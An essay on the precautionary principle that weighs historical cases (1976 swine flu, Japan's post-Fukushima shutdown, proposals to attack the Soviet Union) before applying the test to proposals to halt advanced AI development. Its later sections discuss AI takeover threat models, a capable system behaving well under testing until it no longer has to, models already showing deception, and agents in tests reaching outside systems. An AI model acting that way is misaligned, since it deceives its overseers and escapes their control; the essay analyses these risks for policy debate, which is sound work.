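The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because each one carries some risk. If a threat of harm is enough to stop the bacterium, it is also enough to stop a ban on it, since farmers would keep using fertiliser that pollutes streams. In one of Sunstein's examples, strict testing rules for new medicines protect patients from unsafe drugs, but other patients die while waiting for good ones.

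In his view the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They focus most on dangers that come easily to mind, dislike losing what they have more than missing a gain, and tend to think of nature as benign.

Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle is about logic. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* doesn't answer it by blaming much of the opposition to precaution on vested interests and on scientists who won't admit how much they don't know, though that may describe some critics. A better answer is to limit the principle to catastrophic harms and proportionate responses. Sunstein proposed a version of this, the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which officials who face a possible catastrophe and can't estimate the probabilities give extra weight to the worst case, while still counting the costs and risks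 of the precaution.

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), added a consistency requirement. A rule should state how severe and how well understood a harm must be to justify a precaution. Officials then apply the same standard to the precaution's own side effects. If the ministry's standard is "ruined soil, by a known mechanism", a ban on the bacterium passes because its side effect, polluted streams, is less serious than ruined soil. Spraying the valley may fail because it could ruin the soil by a well-understood mechanism.

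American regulators responded proportionately to the risk from nitrites, which manufacturers add to bacon and ham. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can form chemicals that cause cancer, but nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal food poisoning. Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that regulators rejected a ban and in 1978 required bacon makers to use less nitrite and add a compound that blocks the harmful reaction. The meat industry changed its methods more widely, and within about 20 years the average nitrite left in cured meat had fallen by four-fifths, with no loss of protection against botulism.

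These replies successfully defend precaution when one side's worst case is much worse than the other's. When both the threat and the remedy could be catastrophic, a precautionary rule applied consistently to both gives no answer, and the officials have to compare them in some other way.

### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

In January 1976 a new flu virus made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that caused the pandemic of 1918–1919, which killed 40 to 50 million people.

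*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes what officials knew that March, when David Sencer directed the government's Center for Disease Control (CDC). Blood tests showed that the virus had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits, but nobody had found a case in the surrounding towns. People under 50 had no antibodies to it. Officials also had to decide quickly, because manufacturers, who grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished that year's supply. Once the manufacturers slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did, they could not start again for several months.

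In a memo to his superiors, Sencer called a pandemic a "strong possibility, probability unknown", according to Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009). He recommended offering the vaccine to the entire population, arguing that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". The programme would cost about $137 million, whereas the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination would prevent all of a similar loss, the programme was worth paying for when the chance of a pandemic was above 3.5%, or above 7% if it would prevent half. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March and later said, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

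Both choices were risky, because the vaccine could also do harm. Field trials found it safe, but they were too small to reveal an injury that affects only one person in 100,000.

Vaccination began on 1 October. Within ten weeks about 45 million people had received the vaccine, and doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. By mid-December the CDC knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal, and on 16 December officials stopped the programme. The epidemic that the vaccine was meant to protect against never occurred. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) reports that a nationwide search found 1,098 people who developed the syndrome between October and January, 532 of whom had recently had the vaccine. Some of the 532 would have fallen ill anyway. The excess was just under one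 case per 100,000 vaccinations, or somewhat over 400 people in all.

Sencer and Millar still think the government was right to put protection first. The decision was largely Sencer's, and he lost his job after it, so he had good reason to defend it. But his case is stronger than the programme's reputation suggests. If about 6% of the excess cases were fatal, as in the early reports, the vaccine killed roughly 25 people. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans. Counting only deaths, vaccinating everyone was worthwhile if the chance of another pandemic like that was above about 0.1%, or 0.2% if the vaccine would have prevented only half the deaths.

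That comparison is with doing nothing, but one member of the CDC's advisory committee wanted to make the vaccine and store it until the virus appeared again. By some accounts, Sencer and a few others dismissed the idea during a break in the meeting because distribution would take too long. Their concern was reasonable. In 1957, only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the outbreaks became massive, and in 1976, ten weeks of vaccination reached only about a fifth of the population.

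The case for storing the vaccine grew stronger as the year went on. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. Monkeys in an American study became only mildly ill. Swine flu was not spreading anywhere. Officials reconsidered the programme, but they had never written down what evidence would make them hold the vaccine back. Congress's auditors later recommended setting points for formal review whenever a programme starts with so little data. Sencer and Millar concede that presidential backing makes a programme harder to change or stop.

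Hansen and Tickner classify the programme as a false alarm but don't think it was obviously an overreaction, given what scientists knew. They say its unforeseen effects were serious because of its scale. At a rate of one injury per 100,000 people vaccinated, vaccinating a million people first would have harmed about ten.

### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power station. Over the next 14 months Japan's other reactors closed one by one for routine inspections, and their owners could not restart them amid public opposition. Two ran again for about a year, but otherwise the country had no nuclear power until 2015. Reactors had previously supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. Power companies burned imported gas, oil and coal instead, and raised their prices.

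Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated how many people died because of the higher electricity prices. Prices rose by as much as 38%, depending on how much each region had relied on nuclear power. If expensive electricity makes people heat their homes less, very cold weather should cause more deaths where prices have risen more. The researchers found this pattern in data from Japan's 21 largest cities and estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014. They compared this with 1,232 deaths from the accident, which they attributed to the evacuation, and concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

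The estimate has some weaknesses. The government was urging people to save electricity, so some homes would have been colder even at the old prices, and regions that depended on nuclear power may have differed in other ways. But the economists counted only deaths from cold, not any caused by smoke from burning the extra fossil fuel. The 21 cities held about 28% of the population, and if the rest of the country suffered equally, the national total would be about 4,600 deaths.

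A larger problem with comparing the deaths from cold to the deaths at Fukushima is that closing the reactors could not prevent an accident that had already happened. The deaths from cold should instead be compared with the number of deaths the closures prevented in later accidents, which nobody can observe. Counting only deaths, the shutdown would have had to prevent nearly four accidents like Fukushima in four years to be worthwhile. Few people thought the remaining reactors were that dangerous.

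But a later accident could have been much worse. In March 2011 the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission gave the prime minister a worst-case scenario in which people up to 250 kilometres away, including those in Tokyo, might have needed to leave. If an accident on that scale would kill 100,000 people, the shutdown breaks even if the probability of one over the four years was about 4.6%. The study provides a useful figure for C, which people had largely ignored, but none for p or L. The journal version has a more modest title, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021).

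The government also had smaller measures available. It could have had the reactors safest from tsunamis inspected first, and it could have helped elderly people with their winter bills. Help with bills would have prevented some of the deaths even with every reactor closed.

### Proposals to attack the Soviet Union

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and it had far more of them for years afterwards. Some people wanted to use that advantage while it lasted. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the West threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy. In August 1950 the US navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Within days Orvil Anderson, the general who ran the Air War College,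 told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to. The air force suspended him. President Truman's administration disowned Matthews' speech, and President Eisenhower's administration formally rejected preventive war in 1954.

The danger was real, since the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, but the case for attacking first to prevent a future war was weak. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed the plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities if war broke out. They expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a fall of 30–40% in Soviet industrial capacity. They did not expect the bombing alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into western Europe. A preventive attack would have killed millions of people and probably started a world war at once.

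Even a serious threat of attack could have been destabilising. A Soviet government that expected American bombing would have had reason to speed up work on its own bomb, hide its factories or invade western Europe first. People who assess a drastic measure often assume that nobody else will react while they carry it out.

No nuclear war followed, which is strong evidence against the view that war was nearly certain but doesn't prove that the advocates of restraint were right. Suppose an observer in 1950 considered two theories equally likely, one that put the chance of nuclear war within 40 years at 90% and one that put it at 10%. After 40 years without a nuclear war, the observer should give the first theory a probability of only 10%. But if the first theory had put the chance of war at 30%, its probability would fall only from 50% to about 44%. Luck may also have played a large part in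 avoiding war, particularly during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

No one can observe what an attack would have led to, either. Soviet resistance might have collapsed, or the war might have lasted a decade. The better argument for restraint is based on what the Harmon committee could already tell its superiors in 1949, and that argument would have been just as good if a war had come later.

### The unilateralist's curse

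Some drastic measures need only one willing actor among many. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which each member could take a step that affects everyone. Even if all members care only about the common good, someone will take the step more often than is best, because one member who overestimates the benefits is enough.

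Suppose ten governments could each cool the planet by spreading particles in the stratosphere, and that doing so would be harmful. Each government studies the question independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. With 20 governments, it would be about 88%.

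*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the unilateralist's curse with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. An experienced bidder allows for this by bidding less. Similarly, a government that alone favours cooling the planet should ask why nobody else has done it.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position defer to the group to some extent. Schubert (2022) lists several ways to do so, such as adopting a procedure for deciding together or talking to the others before acting. Requiring even one other government to agree reduces the chance of the harmful act from 65% to 26%. Requiring two others reduces it to 7%, and requiring six of the ten to approve reduces it to about one in 7,000. Agreement offers much less protection if the governments all rely on the same faulty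 climate model.

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. Suppose cooling the planet would help, but each of ten governments independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. If any government could veto the plan, it would be blocked 65% of the time. If only six had to approve, it would be blocked about once in 600 times.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post replying to Bostrom and colleagues, defends people who act without permission and notes that others often cite the curse when they want to stop someone. The complaint has some merit, since a scientist who publishes an unwelcome warning is also acting alone, and a rule of deference could keep that scientist quiet. But other people can check a warning and reject it, which they can't do with particles already in the stratosphere.

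For the nitrogen bacterium, the curse applies mainly to release, because the bacterium spreads across borders and a province that wrongly releases it also makes that choice for its neighbours. A wrongful ban mostly harms the province's own farmers, and the province can lift it if neighbours who use the bacterium get good results.

### Warnings that people ignored

Officials sometimes need to act even when they are unsure. The strongest evidence for this is the European Environment Agency's two-volume *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013), which collects cases where regulators waited too long. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported on the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last common form of asbestos until 1999. A Dutch study that the agency cites estimated that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared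 about 34,000 people and saved 41 billion guilders (roughly 19 billion euros).

The delay in regulating asbestos was inexcusable, but it is weak evidence for drastic measures against undemonstrated harms. By 1965 doctors had known for decades that the dust scarred workers' lungs, and they had good evidence that it caused cancer. Regulators could have acted on what doctors already knew, and factories could have reopened if the doctors had been wrong.

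Hansen and Tickner, writing in the agency's 2013 volume, looked for errors in the other direction. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. To count as a false alarm, a case had to be one where regulators had acted against a suspected risk, and where later science showed with high confidence that the risk did not exist. Their full list divides like this:

| Verdict | Cases |
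|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The remedy created a risk of its own | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were swine flu, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American regulators' reluctance to let companies irradiate food to kill germs, and extra maize planted in 1971 as a precaution against a crop disease that did much less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution where it is warranted.

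Four out of 88 isn't the rate at which regulators raise false alarms, because the 88 include cases where the science gave no clear answer about the risk itself. Among the cases with a clear answer, 28 were real risks and four were false alarms, so one in eight was false. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the share would be 36 out of 64, or 56%. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and a few of their verdicts are debatable. For example, they list monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe, as a real risk.

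Their definition also leaves out some of the harm that critics of precaution worry about. A commentary published by Cambridge Network points out that it excludes alarms that never led to regulation. One of these was the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which led British parents to vaccinate fewer children although no regulator restricted the vaccine. The definition also excludes cases where the remedy created a new danger, which is the problem Sunstein complains about. The saccharin label lasted until 2000, 23 years after the decision to require it, although Hansen and Tickner suggest that people can catch over-regulation quickly.

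Both sides chose their cases in ways that favour a particular answer. The European Environment Agency's 2013 volume consists mostly of warnings that proved correct, and the 2001 volume entirely so. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but found none suitable. Anyone who starts from warnings that came true will conclude that people should have listened. Hansen and Tickner took most of their 88 cases from a few critics of regulation, who had picked cases that best suited their argument. Writers who cite only swine flu and Fukushima are also selecting cases that favour one answer.

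A fair test would start with every warning scientists raised in a given period, including the forgotten ones, and follow what happened to each. The environment ministry could begin such a record by writing down each warning it receives this year, how it responds and what the response costs, before anyone knows which warnings were right.

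## Applying the test to a halt in AI development

Some AI researchers want a worldwide halt to work on the most advanced systems, which would be a far more drastic measure than spraying one valley. They would object to the word "drastic", because they see building machines more capable than people as the drastic course and think a cautious society would stop.

A worldwide halt is wide in scope and rests on harm that nobody has demonstrated, though governments could lift it. Building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would be at least as wide in scope and much harder to reverse. But a company that builds one to sell isn't acting out of fear, so the rule that restricts it is cautious exploration, as with a full release of the nitrogen bacterium. Under that rule, nobody should run a trial unless people could survive an unexpectedly bad result.

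Some developers do build partly out of fear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A company with that motive is also responding to a harm that nobody has demonstrated, so its decision to build has to pass the same test as a halt.

### What supporters of a halt propose

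Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the bleakest case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it scores well, so its aims may match theirs only in the situations that training covered. Similarly, humans evolved a taste for sweetness because sweet food supplied energy, then invented sweeteners that supply none. They argue that a system much more capable than people, with aims skewed in this way, would take the land and energy that people need for its own purposes, and nobody could stop it. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but they first learn whether their methods work on a dangerous one when they build it, and if the methods fail, they can't try again.

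Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that makes it illegal to build superintelligence anywhere. Powerful AI chips would have to be kept where inspectors could monitor them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a very low limit of eight of the best chips of 2024 for any owner who isn't monitored. The treaty would also ban publishing research that makes AI more efficient, because better methods let people do more with fewer chips. If a country built a forbidden data centre and ignored every warning, other countries would sabotage it or, as a last resort, bomb it.

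Aguirre proposes a narrower halt, which would keep developers from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. They could keep building "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as it lacks that combination. Governments would make companies account for the computation they use to train and run systems, and would then cap both uses. Aguirre thinks regulators could enforce the caps through chip makers, because only a handful of companies make these chips and they could build the caps into the hardware, as phone makers build in security features. Anyone who built a system with all three properties would be liable for the harm it did, even if they had been careful. The liability and the accounting could start now, but lasting limits would need international agreements.

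David Chapman, a writer who trained as an AI researcher, would shut AI down unless someone finds a specific path to a good future and people have reason to be confident about following it. In *Better without AI* (2023), he worries less about superintelligence than about systems that are powerful but not mind-like, such as the ones that choose what people see online. He fears that these systems will leave societies unable to understand what is happening to them. He would use ordinary law and public pressure to end the mass collection of personal data and the targeted advertising that pays for it, and to make developers replace today's poorly understood neural networks with safer technology.

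Like the Wingspread rule, Chapman's condition puts the burden of proof on developers, who could hardly meet it. But his measures are much milder than his conclusion. Governments could adopt most of them, and later repeal them, without a treaty. The measures would also do little about the systems that frighten Yudkowsky and Soares, because a company that sells AI directly to customers doesn't need targeted advertising.

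Calls for a halt have become more urgent as AI does more of the work of AI research. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests early 2028 as a median date for superintelligence if nobody slows down, and thinks that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause, or very aggressive slowing, within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause. Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to stop until security and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) are much better.

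### What opponents propose instead

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that governments can't simply compromise between people who fear superintelligence and people who don't, because defences against one set of risks can worsen the other. Restricting powerful AI to a few supervised developers might help contain a superintelligence. But if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, the restriction would mostly concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few models. Similar dependence on Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread widely in the 2000s.

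They would rather build resilience, the capacity to limit damage when something goes wrong. Most of their measures, including early warning systems, more technical experts in government and protection for whistleblowers, would help however AI develops. They also favour competition and the open release of models, but admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They say governments should pursue competition and open release cautiously and be ready to change course.

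Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. They compare catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Research could similarly show whether the assumptions behind an AI takeover are true. They would fund studies of how criminals actually use AI, require companies to report failures, and get researchers who disagree to design studies together. All of this is worth doing, but unlike measuring an asteroid, which doesn't bring it any closer, learning some facts about very capable AI may require building it.

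In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan list three factors that make a government's intervention extraordinary: restricting people because of anticipated harm, particularly when less restrictive alternatives exist; limiting the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm; and bypassing normal government processes, for instance through emergency orders. The more of these factors apply, the stronger the justification has to be.

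A halt clearly has the first feature. Whether it has the second depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. If criminals might misuse a model, its developer is only indirectly responsible, as Kapoor and Narayanan say. If the model itself might escape control, its developer would directly cause the harm, and restricting developers is no stranger than restricting the owner of a leaking dam. A ban on publishing research or owning nine chips would still affect many people unconnected to either danger. The third feature is avoidable, because a legislature can enact a halt or ratify a treaty. The three features therefore count heavily against an emergency order to prevent misuse, and much less against a treaty on superintelligence.

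They also object that enforcement would have to keep growing. Trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and inspection, and sometimes military force, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck in AI, where rivals can match the leaders within months. They ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop, and whether they would ban open models, license every release, or prevent researchers from moving abroad. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

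Yudkowsky and Soares's answer to the question largely confirms the objection. They would set the limit at eight chips and ban the research because they too expect that a dangerous system will need less computation over time.

By November 2026, the opponents of drastic measures had accepted more of the other side's view of AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the idea that it will automate AI research. They say that many of AI's strongest critics, and many AI chief executives, assume a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues instead expect people and organisations to determine how fast things change. For example, even if AI finds drugs much faster, each drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. They also report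 that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote when asked to do open-ended research.

The drug example is convincing about AI's benefits and its effects on most jobs, but less reassuring about catastrophes. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and an AI that had escaped control wouldn't have to wait either.

### The same questions for both courses

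A halt in AI development could be reversed, though progress might take years to recover. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market and lifted the ban after twenty days, but the ban stopped only sales, not research. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a pause in development would probably scare off investors, leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress. A three-year halt might then delay progress by ten years. That would be a real loss, but people could still decide to start again, whereas nobody knows how to switch off an AI system that is better at avoiding shutdown than its operators are at shutting it down.

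The side effects of a halt include delayed cures, inspectors with wide powers, and weaker tools for people who defend computer networks. According to Aguirre, the side effects of building include mass unemployment, weapons that more people can make, and a few companies running much of the economy. He expects many of these problems even if alignment succeeds. Each side accuses the other of concentrating power, and both are partly right. A halt that exempted a few licensed laboratories would be the worst kind in this respect, because it would protect the leaders' position while leaving most of the danger in place.

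Rivals complicate both courses. RogerDearnaley, a LessWrong user commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), gives a simple argument against stopping alone. Suppose Anthropic believes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone would then lower everyone's odds by 20 percentage points. But every company can believe this about itself. If three companies each give themselves 80% and the others 60%, all three keep going and at least two are wrong. Even the best case in the example leaves a 20% chance of disaster, which is a strong reason for all three to stop together.

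A joint halt needs enforcement, but bombing forbidden data centres, as has been planned, would be a poor way to enforce it. Like the threats of war that some Americans wanted to make against the Soviet Union, the plan would give a frightened government reason to hide its work or strike first.

Both courses have smaller alternatives. People who want AI's benefits could build Aguirre's tools first and leave autonomous general systems until later. People who fear misuse could spend more on resilience, which may provide most of the protection needed. For instance, screening orders for synthetic DNA makes a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI. Resilience does much less against a fast takeover, though either side could use the information-gathering described in *Radical Optionality*.

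Nobody has obtained consent for either course. Aguirre says that overwhelming majorities want slower, more careful development and don't want AI that replaces them, which is a problem for companies that are building such AI anyway. But someone who tells a pollster that AI should slow down hasn't agreed to a limit on how many chips they may own.

Neither building a superintelligence soon nor enforcing a halt with air strikes passes the test. Building one soon is worse on reversibility, and the two are about equally bad on the reactions of rivals. A negotiated halt with inspections does much better than either, if one is possible.

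### Three premises that decide the matter

Much depends on whether warning signs will come before irreversible harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to, because organisations try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its developers would withdraw it and fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a sufficiently capable system would know when people were testing it and behave well until it no longer had to. In that case, q in the staging formula, the chance that a trial reveals the harm, would be close to zero for the most important harm, and staging would be useless against it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem and point out that developers can look inside a model for signs of deception and use other AI systems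 to catch it.

The evidence so far partly supports each side. In 2026, AI agents being tested reached outside systems. This warning came well before anything irreversible happened, but development continued. A warning helps only if someone acts on it, and Jurkovic thinks lobbying Washington for a pause becomes promising only after an incident about ten times as severe as an earlier one involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anyone who relies on warnings should say now which warning would make them stop.

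The second premise is that inspectors could verify a halt. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a secret project evades them and succeeds. The chance that this happens at least once is about 14% over three years and 40% over ten. At 1% a year, it is about 10% over ten years. Inspections that are good enough for a three-year halt may therefore be far too weak for a twenty-year one. The largest training runs need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and that favours Aguirre's plan for now. As methods improve, smaller and less visible centres will be enough, which favours Kapoor and Narayanan in the long run.

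Nobody has built the means to verify a halt. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow AI development across all the leading developers. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create these tools.

Supporters of a halt disagree about what to do in the meantime. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's view that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, the group thinks American developers should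 resume, as slowly as they can without losing. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, much longer than the American lead.

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible" and "undesirable", and the second objection depends partly on the first. The fear that an authoritarian state will develop powerful AI first is a reason to oppose a pause by the United States alone, or an agreement that China could cheat on, but not a halt that both countries could verify.

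The last premise concerns the harm from delay. In September 2026, Amodei predicted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year halt would result in 60 million additional deaths, equal to about 0.7% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the halt would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the threshold would be about 3.7 points.

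That cut is p × e, where p is the chance of extinction without a halt and e is the share of that danger the halt removes. If p is 10%, a halt would be worthwhile if it removed 7% of the danger in the first case or 37% in the second. If p is 1%, it would have to remove 70% in the first case, and even a perfect halt would not be worthwhile in the second. The calculation overstates the harm from delay because it is based on the cures arriving at once and on medical AI stopping too, which Aguirre doesn't want. It also leaves out future generations, who would have the most to lose from extinction.

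People argue mostly about p. But Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that restrictions make catastrophe more likely, by creating single points of failure and drawing attention away from other defences. If they are right, e may be negative, in which case no value of p can justify a halt. Evidence that inspectors can find hidden data centres would be more likely to change their minds than another estimate of the chance of extinction.

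On present evidence, an immediate, indefinite halt would depend on inspections that nobody can yet carry out, while continuing at full speed depends on warnings that may not come and that governments may ignore. The sensible response to both problems is to develop the means of stopping AI development and to practise using them.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects including alignment, and kept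 its existing models on sale. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

As an experiment, the company also began waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait is a small first step toward slowing recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one. Amodei would like a law that initially sets the wait at 60 to 90 days and lets an agency lengthen it.

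Amodei calls the six-week training delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true in calendar time, but Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model it puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic postponed one stage of the work while its researchers carried on with the rest, so about 95% of the six-week delay is lost. The waiting periods are more effective. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate their effect on the arrival of superintelligence.

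| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
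| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The figures assume that developers observe the waits throughout the period of rapid progress. Even then, the delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year.

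All these numbers come from closely related models, so their agreement is weak evidence. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changed one main assumption, how fast AI improves at judging whether research has real value, and the date at which AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything moved from June 2027 to February 2029. A forecast that can shift by 20 months is too imprecise to reliably distinguish two days from five. It can still be used to show that the training delay matters much less than the waits, because that follows from what each of them stops.

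Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the whole approach is wrong. He imagines someone driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that they can hardly see their own hand, and says the only safe thing is to stop the car. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing down to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 km/h would have been fairer.

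His image shows that the dispute depends on whether there will be warning signs. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so slowing from 90 to 50 shortens it by about 70%, and slowing to 85 by about 11%. Either helps only if the driver can see the edge before reaching it. If there will be warning signs, slowing down gives people more chance to act on them, and a large reduction helps far more than a token one. If there will be none, Häggström is right that no speed is safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the related complaint that Amodei claims careful work can make the risks very small but doesn't argue for it.

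### What a short pause can teach

A pause that gains only three days can still be a useful trial, and a much safer one than most. Lifland wants far more but sees the 14-day wait as valuable practice.

Anthropic's announced pause can show whether outsiders are able to verify one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Readers can't tell from the announcement, but someone with access to the company's computing records could. Anthropic already has outside evaluators working inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. If they can't tell a real pause from an ordinary gap in the schedule, inspectors from a hostile government have little chance of doing so.

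*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a procedure that an auditor could follow for the wait. The developer sends the auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, then may use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. The wait could start at 10 days and rise to 90. In an emergency, such as needing to counter a harmful model that was already loose, the auditor could release one named version early. The fingerprint proves when the wait started and which model it covers, but not that the model was used only for testing, so the auditor would also need records of what the company's computers were doing.

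The trial can also show whether 14 days is long enough to find serious problems. Anthropic could record the day its testers discover each one. If nearly all of them turn up in the first three days, a longer wait may add little. If testers are still finding new ones on day 13, the period is too short, just as four weeks was too short for fialuridine. A two-week test will miss problems that appear only after months of use or when thousands of agents work together.

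The case for any pause, including a halt until 2040, assumes that safety work makes good use of the time. Six weeks is too short for deep research on alignment but long enough to fix known weaknesses in security. Anthropic should therefore have written down in November what it needed to finish before training could start, so that being "satisfied" in January depends on more than the company's own opinion.

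The experiment also tests whether rivals will follow. According to Parekh, when Amodei first called for slowing down in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed in public the same day, though neither Washington nor Beijing took up the idea. Agreeing required no sacrifice from the companies, but matching a 14-day wait would. Whether any of them does so by the spring will therefore be better evidence about a negotiated halt than another joint statement.

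## Acting provisionally on what is understood

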